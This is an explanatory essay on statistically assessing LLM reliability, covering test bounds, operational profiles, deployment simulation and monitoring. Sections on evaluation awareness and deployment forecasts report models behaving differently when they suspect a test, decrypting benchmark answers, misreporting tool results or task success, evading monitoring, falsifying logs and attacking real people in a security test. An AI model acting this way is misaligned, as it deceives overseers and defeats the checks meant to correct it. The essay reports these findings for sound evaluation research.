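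A model that answers reliably with one prompt can fail when other text is added. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in all 20 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. When told to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this instruction alone and got 100 correct answers out of 100. By the formula for clean records, that puts the failure probability below 3%. When the same instruction was included in longer prompts, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

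### What the retyped letter inherits

When Dong and colleagues reworded each prompt once, GPT-5 failed 2.7% of the tasks it had passed in the original wording, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 14% of those it had passed. GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the original prompts, so if the rewordings were about as hard, a pass on one wording reduced its expected failure rate on another by only about a third.

The insurer's letter has passed 300 times. This is better evidence than a single pass because it almost rules out luck on the original wording, and it also shows that the model can connect this request with the right label. The retyped letter will therefore probably get the right label too, but the 1% limit does not apply to it.

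To get a limit that applies, the insurer could collect 300 retyped copies of the letter and run each once. If all the answers were correct, the 1% limit would hold for the average error rate across copies of that kind. The runs would cost little, but somebody would have to produce the copies. If a model writes them, they may lack the typos that cause the most errors.

The insurer can avoid some of this work by having its program ignore differences in spacing and line breaks when it looks up a standard letter. A copy that differs only in those ways then gets the stored label. The program should not ignore differences in wording, because "I want to cancel" and "I don't want to cancel" are nearly identical strings with opposite meanings. A copy with changed words still has to go to the model or a clerk. Even if the model does well on such copies on average, it may fail every time on a particular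 one. Reading that letter would be quicker than having the tester run it another 300 times to find out.

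## Estimating the failure rate over future prompts

Most of the insurer's free-text letters are not copies of a standard letter, and nobody can run 300 versions of each one. For these letters, the insurer wants a limit on the average failure rate, such as at most one misfiled letter in 1,000 over the next year. That rate depends on the model and on what customers write.

### The operational profile

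The operational profile gives each possible prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$ of being the next one to arrive. If the model's failure probability on that prompt is $p(x)$, the failure rate is

$$F = \sum_x \pi(x)\,p(x)$$

Zhao gives this sum for ordinary deterministic software, where $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1. For a language model that samples its answers, $p(x)$ can also lie between 0 and 1.

Nobody can write out the sum for every possible free-text prompt, but we can sum over kinds of letter instead, using each kind's share of the post in place of $\pi(x)$ and its average failure probability in place of $p(x)$. Here are two invented insurers that use the same model with the same instruction.

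| Kind of letter | Failure probability | Share at first insurer | Share at second insurer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change of address | 0.02% | 80% | 30% |
| Cancellation | 0.1% | 15% | 20% |
| Disputed claim | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| **Failure rate** | | **0.08%** | **0.53%** |

The first insurer's failure rate stays within the limit of one in 1,000, and the second's is five times that limit, which supports Zhao's point that reliability depends on the user. Users can also differ in what they count as a failure, for instance when a letter contains both a complaint and a cancellation.

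Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show the effect with real test scores. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first set, those scores imply 87% correct answers overall. If 90% resemble the second set, they imply 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change of mix takes it only from 89% to 85%. The two models are nearly level for the first user and 26 percentage points apart for the second. (The researchers chose these mixes as illustrations and did not measure what anyone actually asks.)

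### Finding faults and estimating a rate

Suppose a tester writes 500 deliberately awkward letters and the model misfiles 60. The insurer now has 60 useful examples, but 12% is not the model's failure rate on customers' letters, because nobody knows how often customers write such awkward ones. Zhao calls this debug testing, and contrasts it with acceptance testing, in which the system is tested as if it were already in service, to check whether it fails rarely enough. He compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

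The number of faults in a program is a poor measure of its reliability because some faults almost never cause a failure. Zhao cites Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

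Testing also tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so debugging brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

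When the model fails, the insurer usually rewords the instruction, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Rewording it changes every prompt the system sends. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in ordinary software a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The insurer should therefore use awkward letters to improve the instruction, then freeze it and estimate the failure rate from a fresh random sample.

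### What 3,000 correct answers show

Suppose the tester draws 3,000 letters at random from the post, runs each once and finds every label correct. The zero-failure bound used for a single letter also applies to the average failure rate over the post. With 95% confidence, that average is at most about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% just meets the insurer's target and would still mean 2,000 misfiled letters a year.

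The insurer has to compare its target with the upper bound, not the estimate. In Zhao's example, a billing service has a 2.5% limit on serious failures. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% but an upper bound of 2.9%, so the insurer does not accept the service, although its true failure rate may well be low enough.

A good model can easily fail the insurer's test. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, the chance of 3,000 correct answers is 22%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%. One failure in 3,000 raises the upper bound to 0.16%. An insurer that wants to tolerate one failure and still get an upper bound of 0.1% needs about 4,750 letters, and it has to choose that number before testing starts.

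Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million letters without a failure, as many as the runs needed for a single prompt, and the input again costs $24,000. But the insurer takes 18 months to receive that many letters, and one clerk would need 25,000 hours, or about 16 years, to label them at 30 seconds each. Even double labelling may not be accurate enough, because at the 2% error rate assumed earlier, two independent clerks would both mislabel 0.04% of letters, which is 400 times the failure rate the insurer is trying to show.

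### The limits of testing

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most $10^{-9}$, or one failure every $10^{10}$ hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

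The wait is so long partly because a flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, so each input must have a tiny chance of failure. If a system receives $K$ inputs per hour, a test of one input takes $T$ hours, and the permitted failure probability over $t$ hours is $P$, the expected time to the first failure is about

$$\frac{T K t}{P}$$

If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input an hour takes 32 years instead of 1.14 million years, and testing one that receives one input a month takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this exception aside because such systems usually don't run in real time. They add that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program.

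A letter-sorting model is closer to the exception. It can process test letters far faster than customers write them, and many copies can run at once. But to support a claim of one failure in a billion letters, the insurer would still need three billion correct answers. Collecting that many letters would take 1,500 years, and the input would cost $24 million.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. An observer with no prior opinion, who has seen a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure, should give it this chance of running another $t$ hours without failure:

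$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The chance of doing as well again is therefore one half. If we count letters instead of hours, then after 3,000 correct answers there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct, and about a 0.15% chance that a whole year's two million will all be correct.

Computers have since made long tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has eased the statistical problem, but say that doubts about the test software and the oracle then matter more. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to their earlier article. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

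Engineers disagree about what to do when a requirement is beyond that limit. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Some practitioners want to stop using probabilities for design faults, and others cite the difficulty to defend certifying aircraft software without probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. If nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, they would rather say so and let society decide what risk to accept.

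### Using evidence from before the test

The observer with no prior opinion is an extreme case. An insurer may have reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as years of experience with an earlier model. Bayesian inference combines such a prior belief with the test results, but few people can justify a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference, one of the candidate methods Zhao lists for language models, asks for less. The insurer states one belief that it can defend, and the method assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Suppose the insurer has confidence $c$ before testing that the failure rate is at most $a$, and wants to show that it is at most some larger value $b$. After $n$ correct answers, its confidence in $b$ is at least

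$$\frac{c\,(1-a)^n}{c\,(1-a)^n + (1-c)\,(1-b)^n}$$

The least favourable case is a failure rate of exactly $a$ if the belief is right and just above $b$ if it is wrong, because a clean record is then the weakest evidence that the belief is right.

Take $a$ as one in 10,000 and $b$ as one in 1,000. An insurer that starts with 80% confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 correct answers, and one that starts with 90% needs about 830. With 50% it needs about 3,270, which is more than the 3,000 required without any prior belief. (This 95% is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% of a confidence bound.)

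Some of this research starts from the probability that a program has no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. That works for a short, simple program but not for a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The insurer's prior belief has to be about a small failure rate instead.

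A track record could justify 80% confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of $k$ earlier cases and an observer has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next case at $(k+1)/(k+2)$. If four earlier models all achieved a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance that the next model does too would be 5/6, or 83%. But the insurer would have needed about 30,000 correct answers from each earlier model to establish that rate. It would also have to assume that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

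Prior evidence can therefore save a good deal of testing, but it can replace most of it only if the prior belief is already strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who requires a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe from the start that the system meets the requirement.

### When letters fail together

The calculations so far treat each letter as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the tester saves effort by taking 30 letters from each of 100 insurance brokers. Customers of one broker often use the same template, so if the model misreads one of their letters, it will probably misread others.

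Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if failures within a group are unrelated and 1 if the letters in a group all pass or all fail together. With $n$ letters in groups of $g$, the effective number of independent letters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

For 3,000 letters in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 3,000/6.8, or about 440 letters. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, which would allow nearly 14,000 misfiled letters a year. With a correlation of 1, the sample would be equivalent to 100 independent letters, one per broker. The formula is for the variance of an observed failure rate, so using it to adjust the bound when no failures were observed is an approximation.

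A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every letter has the same result. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious one. It is better to avoid the problem by drawing letters individually from the whole year's post, so that few come from the same broker. The sample then represents the year's mix of brokers and templates, though next year's post may contain new ones.

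Letters can also share conditions inside the system, such as a busy server or an out-of-date document that the program inserts into every prompt. Zhao recommends recording these conditions with each result. When a job takes several turns, he suggests that the whole conversation may be the unit to count.

### The chance of a long run without failure

An insurer may care less about the average than about getting through a period with no failure at all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability this way in their method, HIP-LLM. It is the probability that the model succeeds on all of the next $n$ tasks, drawn independently from the operational profile $\pi$. If the failure rate $F$ is known, this is

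$$R(n, \pi) = (1-F)^n$$

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 correct labels in a row is 37%. At one in a million, the chance of a year without a misfiled letter is 14%. Because $F$ is uncertain, the method averages $(1-F)^n$ over the plausible values of $F$. For a single kind of task with no failures so far and a uniform prior on the failure rate, this average is almost exactly Littlewood and Strigini's $t_0/(t_0+t)$.

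HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains and subdomains. For the insurer, a domain might be all letters about claims, with motor and home claims as subdomains. Test results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not for other domains. This helps when some subdomains have few tests. The overall success rate is a weighted average, with weights from the operational profile.

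To see how the sharing works, suppose the domain has a typical success rate $\mu$ and the assessor gives that figure the weight of $\nu$ observations. A subdomain with $C$ correct answers in $N$ tests then has an estimated success rate of

$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

HIP-LLM also learns $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the results, but this example keeps them fixed for simplicity. The assessor may be unsure of both, so the method accepts ranges, called imprecise priors, and reports the resulting range of estimates. Suppose $\mu$ is between 80% and 90% and $\nu$ is between 30 and 100. A subdomain with 19 correct answers out of 20 gets an estimate between 82.5% and 92%. With 1,900 out of 2,000, the range narrows to between 94.3% and 94.9%. Both ends of the small-sample range are below the observed 95%, but the same sharing across subdomains could equally make a bad subdomain with few tests look better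 than it is.

HIP-LLM tests four models, with two coding benchmarks as one domain and the two sets of reading questions as the other. It reports that every model has about an 80–87% chance of success on the next task. This does not fit GPT-4o's test scores, which average only 68% with the paper's weights. The effect of the task mix on GPT-4o is more reliable because it follows directly from the scores.

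They also ran simulations with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct operational profile, a simple model that treated each subdomain separately was off by 0.8 percentage points. HIP-LLM, which gives a range, was off by 0.4 to 1.2 points. In a simulation with ten times as many tests, two of the ranges reported for HIP-LLM's median estimate lie entirely outside the 90% intervals reported beside them. A median cannot lie outside such an interval, so some of these figures must be wrong. The experiments do not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than the simpler method, but its ranges show how much a conclusion depends on the prior.

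HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The insurer's letters meet this condition, since each goes to the model in its own prompt. HIP-LLM excludes long conversations and agents, where one result affects the next.

### When the estimate no longer applies

An estimate holds for one configuration, one operational profile and one oracle. Zhao notes that changes to each can invalidate a different part of the assessment, so they need different remedies.

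If the insurer changes only its labelling rules, it can grade the stored answers again without running the model. If the supplier replaces the model, or the insurer rewords the instruction or changes the decoding settings, the insurer needs new answers but can keep the labels. Rerunning the model on the 3,000 letters costs about $24, excluding the charge for output. The letters remain a fair test only if nobody has used them to adjust the instruction and they still resemble the letters the insurer now receives.

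A change in the incoming letters can be harder to deal with. Suppose the first insurer has its 0.1% bound and then buys the second insurer's business, so that disputed claims rise from 5% to 50% of its letters. Only about 150 of its 3,000 test letters were disputed claims. If the mix of letters within each kind stays the same, the failure rate can grow at most by the largest factor by which any kind's share has grown. Here that factor is ten, so the new bound is 1%. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance, reweighting cannot make up for the missing tests, because the old sample contained no letters about pet insurance.

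Some changes are unannounced, so Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, with a review date set in advance. The insurer could have clerks check 250 random letters a month. If the failure rate jumped to 1%, one month's check would have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. If it rose only to 0.2%, twice the permitted level, the chance would be 39%, and one misfiled letter in 250 would not be enough to show that anything had changed.

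## Testing on prompts that resemble real use

The insurer could draw its 3,000 test letters from its mail because customers had been writing to it for years. If it now wants a chat assistant on its website, it will have no conversations to sample before the launch, so the operational profile will be unknown until then.

Developers of language models have a similar problem before every release. They usually test on prompts that people wrote or picked for the purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why these prompts are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use. Test writers look for problems they already have in mind, so they miss others. They also favour prompts that are likely to cause a failure, as in debug testing. And models can often recognise the prompts as tests.

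Even a simple test of skill can give unreliable results if the model recognises it. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, which already has a large supply of realistic prompts in its users' conversations with earlier models. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

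1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and record the result as a forecast.
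5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and anything sent through the programming interface, so the results do not directly cover an insurer that calls the model from its own software.

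They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours, from producing hateful content to claiming unfinished work was complete. They recorded forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then made the replay more realistic and replaced the forecasts in April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

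Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts, which consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. They compared them on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7.

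Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without extremist content, the score is nine out of ten for simulation and seven out of ten for the difficult prompts. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, simulation scores 20 and the difficult prompts score 16.

A forecaster can also simply assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the last release. For GPT-5.4, this free method did about as well as simulation. The researchers scored a forecast rate $p$ against $K$ flagged replies out of $N$ with

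$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the statistical test found no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
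|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. This was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. This error and the one for untrue facts cancelled out the large gain from correctly forecasting the rise in invented tool results.

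Simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much, so this result doesn't help to decide which forecasts to trust.

The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the two could agree closely and both be wrong. For example, if it wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 replies, a true rate of 5 per 100,000 and a simulated rate of 1 would be measured as about 15 and 11. An error of a factor of five would then look like a factor of 1.4.

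The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before the release. They consider this limited evidence because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. OpenAI therefore uses simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits (OpenAI, *How we measure alignment*, 2026).

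### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it answers messages from its own, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in use. Then

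$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}$$

The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

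Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this. Conversations that use tools are harder to replay. If the insurer's assistant looked up a customer's policy, the replay needs the database as it was that day. Giving an untested model access to the real database could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

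To solve this, the researchers had another model simulate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, the judging model identified the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour in real and simulated sessions then matched to roughly within the margin of error.

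### Public conversations as a substitute

The insurer has no conversations to replay before its first launch, and outside auditors can't see OpenAI's. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free access to OpenAI's models of the time.

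With about 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used them to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the true rate in either direction.

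The public data worked worst for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so few of them can resemble a dispute about a burst pipe. The insurer would probably do better with questions from its own emails and telephone calls, although customers may phrase things differently for a machine. A small pilot would give the insurer real conversations to replay when it next changes the model.

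### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness weakens the inference from a test to use if a model behaves differently when it suspects, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a test. Suppose a model treats a share $a$ of test prompts and a share $b$ of live prompts as tests. Its failure rate is $p_{\text{test}}$ on prompts it treats as tests and $p_{\text{real}}$ on the others. If the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike,

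$$\text{failure rate in test} - \text{failure rate in use} = (a-b)(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

A model might fail 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 90% of test prompts and 5% of live ones, its failure rate is 0.19% in the test and 0.96% in use. The two rates would be equal if the model behaved the same either way, or if it suspected a test equally often in both settings. The forty standard letters avoid the problem because the strings are identical in testing and in use, so the model suspects a test equally often in both. Replayed conversations are meant to approximate this for messages that nobody can list in advance.

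Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9% to 100% of those in each group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without being prompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of conversations in one set of alignment tests.

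These results favor replay, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies aren't its own. Equal averages could also hide a mismatch if the model suspects a test in exactly the conversations where it might do something harmful.

Evidence is mixed on how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so its good behaviour had depended partly on its suspicion.

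In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore fail it and still behave well in real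 use.

A model can also do real harm because it wrongly believes it is in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

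An assessor cannot correct a test score by a fixed amount because the effect can go either way, and the problem is larger with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are in a test.

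Measuring awareness is also getting harder, because researchers often do it by reading the model's written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model could presumably also suspect a test without writing down that suspicion.

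OpenAI found a case where this may already have happened. During part of its training, the o3 model often reasoned about who might be checking its work. In a test that tempted it to falsify a log, this earlier version reasoned that way in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released version reasoned that way in 2.7% and misbehaved in 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about oversight.

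### How use changes after a release

Even a perfect replay uses messages that people wrote to the old model. Once customers find that the insurer's assistant handles simple questions well, they may start to bring it disputed claims. If it fails more often on those, its overall failure rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

The wording of the new model's answers also affects what customers write next. Deployment simulation doesn't capture this effect because it replays only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but doing so might help if a chat assistant asks customers more questions than its predecessor did.

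How people use a model also changes while it is in service. For a typical behaviour in the researchers' data, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its fixed instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

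The insurer can find out how customers respond by giving the new assistant to 5% of them for a few weeks. It should choose them at random because volunteers may ask different questions from other customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues more broadly that control should rest mainly on staged releases like this one, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, though testing before release is still necessary.

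### Checking a random sample

After a release, the insurer no longer has to guess what real use looks like, because it can take a random sample of the model's answers to real prompts and have people check them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did something similar with 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% and of evading monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Customer complaints can't replace such a sample, because customers report only the failures they notice.

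For the letter-sorting system, a check of 250 letters a month was too small to reveal a doubling of the failure rate. Clerks could check 1,000 a month instead, which would take about eight hours at 30 seconds a letter. The insurer could then run a full retest whenever the clerks find four or more misfiled letters in a month.

| True failure rate | Chance of a retest in any month | Average wait for a retest |
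|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 53 months |
| 0.2% | 14% | 7 months |
| 0.5% | 74% | 1.4 months |
| 1% | 99% | 1 month |

This rule catches a large deterioration quickly and causes few false alarms, but it is slow to catch a rate of 0.2%. The insurer can also add up the results over a year to look for that smaller increase. Among 12,000 letters, clerks would expect to find 12 misfiled at a failure rate of 0.1% and 24 at 0.2%. Retesting if they find 19 or more would catch the doubled rate 87% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

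A change in the mix of letters is much easier to detect than a change in the failure rate, because a program can count labels without human checks. The insurer receives about 38,000 free-text letters a week. If 5% usually get a particular label, chance moves that share by only about 0.1 percentage points from week to week, so a rise to 6% would be obvious immediately. Because the model assigns the labels, the rise may come from new errors rather than a change in the letters, but the insurer should investigate either way.

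The insurer should retest without waiting for any count when there is a change such as a new model version, a reworded instruction or a new kind of insurance. Before it switches models, it can run the new one on two weeks of current post without acting on the labels, which costs about $615, excluding output charges. Clerks then check the letters on which the old and new models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

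When clerks find misfiled letters, the insurer can add them to the awkward ones it uses to improve its instruction. OpenAI turned failures of a long-running agent into tests, and found that improving the agent's results on those tests also made it safer in use. But in its work on o3, OpenAI warns that repeatedly fixing the failures that monitoring catches may favour failures that it misses. The insurer should therefore keep drawing fresh random letters for its monthly count, however well the model does on the old failures.

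## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

The insurer wants at most one letter in 100,000 to be misfiled in a way that might wrongly end a policy. That limit allows 20 such letters a year, but clerks who check 1,000 random letters a month would find one, on average, only about every eight years.

To measure a small failure rate $p$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$, a tester who draws letters at random needs about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work this out for a rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one in a million:

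$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

Testing on ten million letters would cost the insurer $80,000 in input charges. The letters would take five years to arrive, and labelling them would take one clerk more than 50 years. Even showing that the rate of serious failures is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 letters without such a failure, or 2,500 hours of labelling. Deployment simulation has the same difficulty.

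Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this work as still at an early stage. All of these methods add an assumption about how failures are distributed, and their estimates are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was right. A prompt that fails once in 200 runs will probably pass, and so will one that fails once in a million, so the test is unlikely to show that the first is much riskier. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures the failure probability of every prompt in a small test. It uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts from the same source.

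They first turn each failure probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Riskier prompts have higher scores. A failure probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 gives −1.93, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.60. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating scores can't produce an impossible probability.

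Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

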